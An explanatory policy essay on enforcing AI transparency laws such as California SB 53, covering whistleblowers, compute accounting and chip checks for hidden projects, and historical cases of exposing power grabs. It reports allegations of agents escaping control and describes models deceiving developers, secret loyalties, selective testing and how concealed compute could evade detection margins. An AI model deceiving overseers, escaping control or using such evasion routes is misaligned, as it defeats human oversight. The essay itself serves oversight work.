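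Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* why a developer may not have to report an incident. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Officials might need a full investigation to establish that these conditions are met, but incident reports are meant to help them decide whether to start one.

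Lawmakers introduced some of these limits late. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one change made to satisfy opponents restricted certain categories to incidents that cause harm. A better rule would use triggers that a company can check quickly, such as a model entering a system without permission. To guard against power grabs, the triggers should include anyone bypassing the review of a training change or switching off logs.

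Most of SB 53's duties would not apply to an especially worrying kind of company, one that has little revenue and keeps its frontier model to itself. Only developers above the $500 million revenue threshold must produce a safety framework and internal-use summaries. According to *California SB 53*, a guide by the law firm Nelson Mullins, the fines also apply only to these developers. Suppose investors put $20 billion into a company that trains a frontier model but sells and releases nothing. It would owe no framework or summaries because it has no revenue, and no transparency report because it has not released the model. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but the state could not fine it under SB 53 for failing to do so.

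A threshold based on spending as well as revenue would cover this company. Other ways of avoiding the law are harder. The revenue test counts affiliates' revenue, so a company couldn't avoid it by splitting up, and the computing test counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning. But a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one could still fall below the computing threshold, so regulators need to be able to adjust that threshold. Lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered, and a state department can now only recommend changes to the Legislature.

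If a disclosure duty begins at public release, a company can delay it by sharing the model in ways that don't legally count as release. Under SB 53, sharing a model primarily for development or evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a company could give a model to chosen partners for months and call it testing. Legislators could end this exemption after 30 days. They could also set fixed dates for the internal-use summaries, which developers can now schedule themselves.

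### Accurate reports that reveal little

SB 53 holds companies to their safety frameworks but lets them decide how much to promise. This rewards vagueness, because a company that promises only to "manage risks responsibly" can hardly break that promise. Ziosi lists the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the law. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company must report only the risk assessments it carries out, and the law sets no minimum standard for them, it can report less by assessing less.

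A fixed set of questions would leave less room for evasion. Companies could state how many people can use a model without its safeguards, who can switch off its logs, and how many training changes were made without review since the last report. An inspector could check each answer against company records, and an employee could recognise a false one.

Companies are unlikely to volunteer details of their internal AI use or government AI contracts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues) scored major developers on what they disclose about their flagship models, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. The index changed some questions and added companies, so the two years are not strictly comparable. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. IBM scored 95, which shows that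 much more disclosure is possible, though IBM may have less to hide than a company at the frontier.

**Selective testing.** In April 2025 Meta advertised Llama 4's high ranking on a chatbot leaderboard, but an unreleased experimental version had earned that ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before the launch.

A company hiding a dangerous ability would want a low score on tests of that ability. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 30% of attempts, and the company runs ten batches of ten attempts each. The chance that at least one batch has no more than one success is about 80%. The company could then publish only that batch and truthfully report a success rate of 10% or less. To prevent this, the rule should require companies to register their tests in advance and report every run.

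Companies can also limit what outside investigators examine. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate the Hugging Face attack. But Mission Local reported that OpenAI restricted them to 18 days of activity in June and July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been. OpenAI had no duty to let them in, so some access was better than none, but the regulator should set the scope of a mandatory inspection.

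**Volume.** A long report can hide an important change. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, found that when US companies changed the wording of their annual reports, share prices barely reacted on release, but returns tended to be lower over the following months. If professional investors overlook such changes, a small state office probably will too. Each report should open with a one-page summary under fixed headings and mark what has changed since the last one.

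Redaction is harder to police because only the company knows what it removed. Since SB 53 already makes companies keep the unredacted versions, a regulator could inspect a random sample each year and fine companies for unjustified redactions.

Even a subpoena may not produce the full text. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (November 2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has tested these allegations yet, but they are a good argument for letting inspectors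 read records on the company's premises instead of relying on what it sends.

### Moving work to affiliates or classified networks

A developer could also let a separately owned company run its model. SB 53's duties apply to companies that train frontier models, so a company that only uses one might not have to disclose anything. A law could solve this by requiring anyone who receives a copy of the model to report how they use it.

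Classified work is harder to cover with disclosure rules, because SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with a federal contract, and it lets companies redact information for national security reasons. Reporting on a model before handing it over for classified use would help, but the report would not cover later changes. Developers could also tell legislators with security clearances how many models and how much computing power they had moved to classified work, and a sudden increase would at least prompt questions.

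### Allegations and penalties under SB 53

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, warned that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The first public allegations of noncompliance came from a nonprofit watchdog, the Midas Project, which compared OpenAI's promises with its published documents.

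The Midas Project's first complaint was that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the company's framework called for in models with high cyber risk. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and admitted that it had no definitive test for such independence.

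The law excuses misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so ambiguous wording can protect the company that wrote it. Courts often interpret unclear insurance policies against the insurer for this reason, and a regulator could interpret safety frameworks the same way.

The second complaint is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published a framework promising to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had published no tiers for three releases between June and September. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and that an older framework remained the foundation of its approach. According to the Midas Project, that older framework doesn't assess loss of control. OpenAI may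 have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 requires developers to publish a summary of such results when they release a model.

California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 yet, and only the attorney general can seek a fine. Attorney General Bonta based his lawsuit on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Four nonprofits also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the unfair competition law in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Such private lawsuits could be a useful backstop if an attorney general is reluctant to act.

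The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year in late November. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million in about ten and a half minutes. It would take in $10 million, the maximum fine in an earlier version of the bill, in less than two hours.

If concealing a fact were worth $20 million to a company and the only penalty were a single $1 million fine, the company would profit from concealment even if the fine were certain. In practice, the company could also lose customers and staff in a scandal.

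Fines tied to revenue would be much harder to ignore. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for providers of general-purpose models. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. A fine that grew each day would also discourage late filing. But a chief executive planning a power grab might treat any fine on the company as a business expense. Under US securities law, executives who knowingly certify false financial reports can go to prison, and a similar rule for AI reports would put the chief executive personally at risk.

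### Insiders who can contradict a false report

A company may report that humans review every training change, and its documents may be consistent with that claim even if it is false. An engineer who has seen changes go through without review can tell inspectors that the report is wrong and which records to request. A company that expects its engineers to do this has a good reason to report honestly.

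Companies have tried to keep former employees quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing equity they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after Vox reported it.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who has protection | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | The attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues |
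| California's general whistleblower law | In force | Employees who reasonably believe someone has broken a law | Government agencies, public inquiries and managers |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | The employer, authorities and, in some cases, the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced in Congress in 2025 | Employees and contractors | Regulators, Congress and the employer |

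If a covered employee under SB 53 suffers retaliation, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. However, Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection, and lawmakers removed contractors altogether. An engineer who maintains the training code might be the first to notice a model's secret loyalty but might not qualify, because safety isn't part of the engineer's job.

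SB 53 also protects employees only when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law's disclosure rules. A chief executive's plan to manipulate an election might be neither. California's general whistleblower law would protect an employee who reported the plan if they reasonably believed it was illegal. A better rule would protect any worker, including a contractor, who reported a hidden change to a model or a false statement about who controls it.

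### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) shows that OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni was public by 2 October 2026. A week later, OpenAI publicly defended the decision, saying an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

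The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

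Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the messages and the policies. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, even from an evaluator it has invited in, and employees who share too much could do real harm. But the researchers also feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because other employees can't tell exactly what they must avoid.

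SB 53 may not protect employees who tell an outside evaluator, such as METR, about a danger. Its list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators, so that disclosure alone would not qualify. Lawmakers could add evaluators to the list and require them to keep trade secrets confidential. Employees would also need written rules on what they may share, and a company should not be able to change those rules after inviting evaluators in.

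### When the whole leadership colludes

If all of a company's leaders are involved in a secret power grab, most internal safeguards fail. The leaders can agree on a false report, certify it and run the channel that receives complaints about it. Personal liability would still give each of them a reason to confess before the others, particularly if prosecutors offered leniency, as they do to members of price-fixing cartels. That reason would be weaker if they all expected to control the prosecutors soon.

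Junior staff could still speak out, but AI may replace many of them, and the company's leaders could confine the project to a few loyal people. Former employees can reveal only what they knew when they left. An independent evaluator could notice inconsistencies if it chose its own samples and had direct access to the company's systems.

People outside the company may also notice the effects. Hugging Face detected the July attack itself, and according to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. But if leaders were secretly training a loyalty into a model, there would be no victim to report it. They would still need a great deal of computing power, and chip suppliers, cloud providers and electricity companies outside their control would hold some of the records.

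## Using computing records to check what companies claim

A company can leave a secret project out of its reports, but the project still occupies chips and draws electricity. Compute accounting uses this to test what the company says about its activity. Outsiders estimate how much computing capacity the company had over a period, then compare it with everything the company says it did:

total capacity = training runs + experiments + service to customers + internal use + idle time

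Training runs here are the final runs that produce finished models. Experiments include the trials, failed attempts and data generation that come before those runs. Internal use means running finished models inside the company, for instance as coding agents. If these three add up to much less than the company's total computing use, an inspector should ask what the remainder was used for.

Outsiders can count chips or calculations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula for converting one into the other:

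calculations = peak calculations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work actually achieves.

### How large a hidden project must be

Suppose a company ran an average of one million chips over three months. Outsiders rely on public information, while inspectors can see the company's accounts and its suppliers' records. The numbers are invented, and each margin is a 90% range.

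| Item | Thousands of chips | Outsiders' margin | Inspectors' margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 1,000 | ±250 | ±20 |
| Training runs | 100 | ±30 | ±5 |
| Experiments | 400 | ±120 | ±15 |
| Service to customers | 350 | ±100 | ±10 |
| Internal use | 100 | ±40 | ±10 |
| Idle time | 50 | ±25 | ±5 |

The parts add up to the total, so the unexplained remainder is zero. If the six errors are independent, the remainder's margin of error is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 300,000 chips for the outsiders and 30,000 for the inspectors. An honest company's remainder would exceed this margin only about 5% of the time.

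A hidden project of exactly that size would exceed the threshold only half the time, because the errors are as likely to shrink the remainder as to enlarge it. To exceed the threshold 95% of the time, the project would have to be about twice as large, or 600,000 chips for the outsiders to detect it and 60,000 for the inspectors.

Public estimates would therefore catch this company only if it were hiding more than half of its capacity. The inspectors do ten times better, but a large project could still fit within their margin of error. A project running 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 30% utilisation would perform about 7 × 10²⁵ calculations in three months, which is probably more than OpenAI used to train GPT-4o, its main model of 2024. The inspectors would have only an even chance of detecting such a project.

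The example also assumes that any errors are unintentional. A company with 60,000 chips to hide could report 460,000 chips' worth of experiments instead of 400,000, leaving no chips unaccounted for. Inspectors therefore have to check each reported use as well as the total.

### What outsiders can estimate today

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes estimates of this kind that cover more companies than the others discussed here. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) combines power figures, financial filings, analysts' estimates and Epoch's own study of large data centres. Epoch also tracks chip sales and ownership, but ownership is a poor guide to use because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips.

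OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over time, which grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the latest figure is equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips, with a 90% range of roughly 1.25 to 2.2 million. Its central estimates for the same date are 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's frontier lab and 0.6 million for SpaceX's. The outsiders' margin of error in the example is therefore realistic for OpenAI but optimistic for Google DeepMind, whose range is 1 to 2.5 million.

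Outsiders know less about how companies divide this capacity. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development and about $2 billion on running models for users. The figures come from press reports of documents OpenAI showed investors that September, so they include projections for the final quarter. They also depend on an accounting assumption, because OpenAI reportedly spread its research computing costs over "multiple years" and Epoch assumed two. Assuming three years would have added another $1 billion.

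OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and it split its computing that year roughly evenly between research and serving users.

OpenAI spent only about a tenth of its 2024 research and development money on the final training of models it released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that published their spending before listing on the stock exchange. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, although the MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model.

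Compute accounting is harder for experiments than for final training runs. Outsiders can compare a final training run with the resulting model, but most experiments leave no public product. Experiments are therefore the easiest place for a company to hide something, and they use the largest part of its research computing.

Securities filings give firmer totals. Anthropic's October 2026 filing shows $8.945 billion in computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. A hidden project costing $50 million would be about half of one percent of the six-month expense, but it could rent more than 11,000 H100 chips for three months at a typical price of $2 per chip-hour.

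### What companies could report themselves

Outsiders would have to guess less if companies published a breakdown of their computing use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI is taking over AI research, several of which concern computing. One is how a company divides its computing among stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of models and service to customers. These figures would supply most of the terms in the accounting identity. They would also be more detailed than the figure Charnock and colleagues propose reporting, which is the share of internal inference that goes to internally deployed models.

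Chan and colleagues think companies could produce these figures fairly easily, because they already track their computing use closely to control costs. Sorting that use into consistent categories would be harder. Companies would also consider the figures highly sensitive, because the figures reveal their resources and research strategy.

Another measure is computing's share of research and development spending. If a company spends $9 billion on computing and $3 billion on staff and everything else, the share is 75%. A rise to 90% could mean AI is replacing researchers, which would leave fewer people to notice a plot. But it could also mean the company started a larger training run or chips became more expensive.

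Chan and colleagues suggest that confidential reports to governments could combine companies' figures into industry-wide totals. That would protect commercial secrets, but a regulator needs each company's own figures to guard against a power grab. If five equally large companies each devoted 10% of their computing to internal use and one doubled its share to 20%, the industry figure would rise only to 12%.

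*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has published measures of staff productivity, AI's role in development and the resources used, and that OpenAI has published similar ones. Neither company has proposed a level at which these measures would trigger limits. Chan and colleagues also warn that outsiders may struggle to verify figures that companies collect themselves, so they need to be backed by records that someone else keeps.

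### Records that cloud providers hold

When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider has its own record of the rental. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should use cloud providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. Providers would identify their largest customers, record the computing they use, check some of their claims and in some cases cut them off.

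Cloud providers already know which chips a customer rented and for how long, because they bill for them, and customers would find it very hard to falsify these records. Many providers also record power consumption and the traffic between machines. Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating a customer's total computing use from such data. The total is useful even if nobody knows what the customer was doing, because it sets an upper limit on how much computing any single project used.

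Heim and colleagues also propose workload classification, which means inferring the type of work from its technical pattern. For example, a large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanges little data with the internet. Software trained on one research dataset could tell different kinds of AI work apart with 95% accuracy. They doubt that this is accurate enough for reports to a regulator. At that rate, a provider that handled 10,000 large jobs a month would misclassify about 500 of them.

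A customer could also hide how much computing it uses by spreading its work across several providers. *Near-Term Verification Methods*, which proposes audits of cloud records to enforce export controls, suggests that providers share data to prevent this. Inspectors would need to combine records even for an honest company, since OpenAI and Anthropic both rent from several providers. Anthropic now rents some capacity from SpaceX, a direct competitor, so one of the companies holding its records has little reason to help it hide anything.

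The United States took a step towards such a system with Executive Order 14110 in 2023. The government began drafting rules that would have made providers identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the system to domestic customers, which would be necessary to catch an American executive attempting a power grab. The order also temporarily required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations.

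### Checking the chips

Billing records cannot reveal what a training run taught a model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system that might, named after a Google DeepMind language model. It has three parts:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a digital fingerprint of the piece of the model in its memory, at random moments that the developer cannot predict.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors check that this transcript would really have produced the fingerprints.
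3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that a company cannot train on chips the inspectors don't know about.

Inspectors would then examine a random sample of the company's chips for fingerprints without a matching transcript, and for signs of tampering. If a hidden run used a fraction q of the chips and left a fingerprint on each, the chance of missing it after inspecting s chips is (1 − q)ˢ. Inspecting 230 chips gives a 90% chance of detecting a run that used 1% of the chips, and the same chance of detecting one that used 0.1% requires inspecting about 2,300.

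Shavit's full calculation allows for chips that happened to save no data. For a company with 100,000 H100 chips, catching a training run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, would take about 24,000 inspections a year. Catching a run 400 times larger would take 60. Monitoring runs of about 10²⁵ calculations worldwide would take roughly 230 staff, slightly fewer than the international nuclear inspectorate has.

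Shavit's proposal comes closest of those here to exposing a secret loyalty, because an auditor could search the transcript for data that taught the model to obey one person. But the system works only for large training runs and needs chips with suitable security features, which many older chips lack. It would also have to exempt some chips, because nobody has found a reliable way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing.

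Other researchers want sensors outside the chips, where the operator's software cannot falsify the readings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how tightly power readings limit the amount of computation an operator could hide. The energy needed for a calculation varies. On an Nvidia A100 chip, changing the number format alone changed it by a factor of 13.5, so the same power reading can correspond to very different amounts of computation.

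In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid work equal to at least 41% of that capacity. Extra checks, such as re-running the declared work, reduced the worst case to 5.9%. At the million-chip company, that would be 59,000 chips, about as many as the inspectors needed to see in the accounts.

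Sensors seem better at recognising the type of work than at measuring the amount. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) called it unproven whether classifiers could withstand deliberate disguise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 chip. A probe on the power supply recorded the current while the chip was idle and while it served users, and software flagged any different pattern. The software caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary work, typically within three seconds.

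The software also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a million chips would produce about 2.7 million false alarms a day, so a real system would have to look for patterns across many chips. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording normal work, the software can learn to treat training as normal and later miss it without warning. Kimpson found that testing the software with known training exposes some of these failures but not all.

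Such sensors would suit a treaty that bans training at certain sites. They are less useful inside a frontier developer, which trains models openly every day. The sensor would detect only that the chips were training a model, so it could not distinguish an executive's secret training run from an authorised one.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounted for this traffic. The method does not cover chips that the operator never declared, so it would also depend on tracking chip sales.

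| Method | Status in December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Public capacity estimates | Available for five developers | Margins often of 25% or more |
| Companies' own breakdowns | Some related figures published | Companies choose the categories |
| Audits of cloud records | Records exist, audits proposed | Developers that own their data centres |
| Power and current sensors | Tested on single chips | Cannot tell one training run from another |
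| Recording data-centre traffic | Proposed | Undeclared chips |
| Chip fingerprints and inspections | Proposed | Small training runs and older chips |

### Plots that leave little trace

Computing records show how much computing a company used, but usually not why. The bill for a thousand chips can be the same whether they are used to plan a coup or write advertisements. If internal use doubled in a month, inspectors would have a good reason to ask for the logs, which they would need to learn anything about intent.

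Many plots would need little computing. An executive who secretly used 4,000 of the million chips would be using one-fifteenth of the smallest number inspectors could reliably detect. Altering an existing model normally takes far less computing than training one from scratch. A plotter who slipped extra data into an authorised training run might need almost no additional computing, and the computing records would show no discrepancy. Someone could also copy a finished model and run it on ordinary chips elsewhere, which Shavit's system was not designed to prevent.

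Compute accounting is therefore a poor way to find a secret loyalty. It is much better at finding plots that need a lot of computing power, such as secretly training a separate frontier model or running a huge AI workforce for one person. Forcing plotters to stay small offers some protection, but less each year as models become more efficient. If the computing needed for a task halves, a project that needed 60,000 chips needs only 30,000, which is at the edge of the inspectors' margin.

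Uncertainty about efficiency also makes the estimates less precise. Denain and Wu assume that the main stage of training achieves between 15% and 35% of a chip's peak speed. The same number of chips running for the same time could therefore have done more than twice as much work at one company as at another. Engineers who raise utilisation add capacity without buying chips, and outsiders would not see the increase in sales or power figures.

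Google and Meta own their data centres, so no outside provider keeps separate records of their computing. Outsiders cannot say with confidence how much of the parent company's computing goes to the frontier lab. Epoch AI's first guess is about half. Heim and colleagues want companies that supply their own computing to face the same rules as cloud providers, but one chief executive could then control both a project and the records of it. Inspectors would have to compare these records with those of chip makers and electricity companies, which show a company's total computing but not how it is divided.

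Government clusters pose a similar problem because secrecy law protects the usage records of classified machines. But the chips come from commercial manufacturers, and a rule could require them to report classified sales to congressional auditors. The auditors would then know the total capacity and could demand an account of how the government used it.

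## When those exposed control the enforcers

Suppose congressional auditors discover that a president has used a classified computing cluster to plan the arrest of his opponents. They tell Congress and the newspapers, and nobody disputes the evidence. The discovery may still make no difference if the president commands the police, the prosecutors and the army, because they are the ones who would have to act on it.

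No other objection to disclosure is as serious, since it would apply even if everyone learned the truth in time. It has three premises:

1. The person exposed commands the enforcers.
2. The enforcers will keep obeying after they learn the facts.
3. Nobody else can stop him.

The first premise is false for a company's chief executive, at least until the army's own systems are secretly loyal to him. It is closer to true for a president, but a president's control can be incomplete. After South Korea's parliament impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol in December 2024, he illegally used his security forces to resist arrest (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). Those forces did not control the courts, and the authorities arrested him in January 2025 under a district judge's warrant (Hong, 2025, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*).

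The third premise depends largely on the second. A crowd has little chance against an army willing to fire on it, but a much better one if the soldiers hesitate. The objection therefore depends mainly on whether the enforcers keep obeying.

### Why each soldier watches the others

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats keeping a government within its limits as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler respects those limits when doing so is in his interest, for instance because he expects enough citizens to resist a breach together. Anyone who resists alone achieves nothing and may go to prison, so each citizen's best choice depends on what the others will do.

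The political scientist Naunihal Singh applied similar reasoning to soldiers in his book *Seizing Power*. He studied coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and examined seven in Ghana in detail, using hundreds of hours of interviews. Singh argues that coups depend on what soldiers believe other soldiers will do. *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Good Authority's review of the book, explains that he rejects two common views: that coups are like battles, won by the stronger side, and that they are like elections, won by the more popular side. According to War on the Rocks, most of the officers told him that their own politics had little to do with their choice and that they joined the side more likely to win. Officers who backed a coup have a reason to say this, but their account also explains why plotters hurry to seize radio stations.

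A fact can change many people's expectations at once if it is common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge. What's common knowledge?* (Farrell, 2015), Michael Chwe, a political scientist at UCLA, gives the example of a march that millions of people want to join, but only if a million others do. He also describes a study in a Mexican village, where a radio drama against domestic violence changed attitudes when people heard it over loudspeakers or at meetings, but not when they heard it alone at home. The study is weak evidence because it covered only one village, and attitudes are easier to change than a soldier's obedience.

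### An example with five commanders

Suppose a president stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign country, and uses it as a pretext to order five army commanders to occupy parliament. The operation fails if at least three of them refuse. If only one or two refuse, they go to prison. Each commander opposes the plan, but will refuse only if he is at least 80% sure that at least two of the other four will also refuse.

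Each of the five commanders has privately seen proof that the president staged the attack. Each thinks that any other commander has only a 40% chance of having seen it, and that those who haven't will obey. Even if everyone who had seen the proof refused, the chance of at least two others refusing would be only about 52%, so all five obey.

Next, suppose someone privately tells each commander that the other four have also seen the proof. This still isn't enough, because each commander assumes the others haven't had the same message. He expects them to keep relying on the 52% estimate and obey, so he obeys too.

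If a television station broadcasts the proof while all five commanders are watching together, each knows that the others have seen it. Refusal becomes possible but not certain, because a commander who still expects the others to obey will obey too. If each now thinks that any other commander has a 60% chance of refusing, the chance that at least two of the other four will refuse is 82%, and all five refuse. At 50%, that chance is only 69%, and all five obey.

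Public knowledge among a small group can be enough for its members to act together. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois present Chwe's example of four people who will each revolt only if at least three do. If each can talk to two others who cannot talk to each other, nobody revolts. If three of them can all talk to one another, those three revolt. This is a reason to brief legislators or officers together instead of separately.

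The process can also spread in stages. In *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks*, Chwe (2000) found that communication helps later joiners learn about earlier ones and creates common knowledge within each stage. But more information doesn't always help. In a model by Jackson (2016), people may revolt together when they know either very little or a great deal about one another's views, but learning the views of just a few others can keep everyone at home. Protests can help where online messages fail, because turning up takes effort or risk, which shows that a person is willing to act.

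### The Peruvian bribery tape

Peru in the late 1990s seemed to illustrate the objection. President Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed judges, opposition politicians and the owners of all the widely watched television channels. He kept receipts and filmed the payments so that he could threaten anyone who turned against him.

In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records to compare what Montesinos paid. He paid politicians less than $300,000 a month in total, judges perhaps $250,000, and television channels more than $3 million. McMillan and Zoido conclude that he saw television as the strongest check on the government. Part of the difference was bargaining power, since he needed only some of the politicians and judges, while a single popular channel could hurt him. But if exposure had been harmless to a government that controlled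 the courts, he would have had little reason to pay the channels at all.

On 14 September 2000, an opposition congressman showed journalists a stolen tape of Montesinos paying another congressman to change sides. Channel N, a cable station with only tens of thousands of viewers, had not taken bribes and played the tape repeatedly. Montesinos ordered the owners of the other channels to play it down, but they began showing it too. The government collapsed, and Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. McMillan and Zoido argue that Peruvians had already suspected corruption, and that television gave them proof that they knew others had seen too.

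Exposure had failed three years earlier. In 1997 Channel 2 reported that the intelligence service had tortured its own agents for talking to the press, and that Montesinos's income far exceeded his salary. The government stripped the station's main owner, Baruch Ivcher, of his citizenship, and a compliant judge handed control to shareholders friendlier to the government. Protesters held noisy demonstrations, but Fujimori stayed in power.

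The tape was more vivid than a tax return, but other things had also changed by 2000. Fujimori had just won an election that many people thought he had rigged, and he and Montesinos turned on each other once the tape was public. The case shows that exposure can break up a ruler's network of helpers. It provides less evidence about how soldiers under orders would respond, because the government fell before anyone found out whether the army would fight for it. A government today could dismiss such a tape as AI-generated, which is one reason Forethought wants better tools for authenticating recordings.

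### Six hours of martial law in South Korea

South Korea's martial law crisis tested soldiers more directly. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television and sent troops and police to parliament, which had the legal power to make him lift it. Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), a translation of the Constitutional Court's ruling, reports that Yoon phoned the police chief six times and ordered troops to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside".

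The police blocked parliament's entrances, and some legislators climbed the walls. Citizens stood in front of military vehicles and helped legislators get inside while reporters broadcast live, according to Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea*. At 01:01, about two and a half hours after the declaration, parliament voted to end martial law, according to Australian Outlook's *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*. All 190 members present voted in favour, including 18 from Yoon's party, and he backed down before dawn.

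The court found that the vote was possible only because the public resisted and the soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. This is good evidence against the second premise. It also suggests that soldiers can resist orders without much confidence that others will join them, because walking slowly is much less risky than mutiny.

Live coverage probably helped. A scholar quoted in KAAL's *South Korea's democracy held after a 6-hour power play* called it the most crucial factor, because shocking videos turned the public against Yoon. The coverage could also have shown soldiers that the whole country was watching. But the troops might have hesitated even without cameras, and there is no way to test that.

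According to GIGA, Yoon had loyalists in crucial military commands, and a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* concludes that South Korea's democracy "barely survived".

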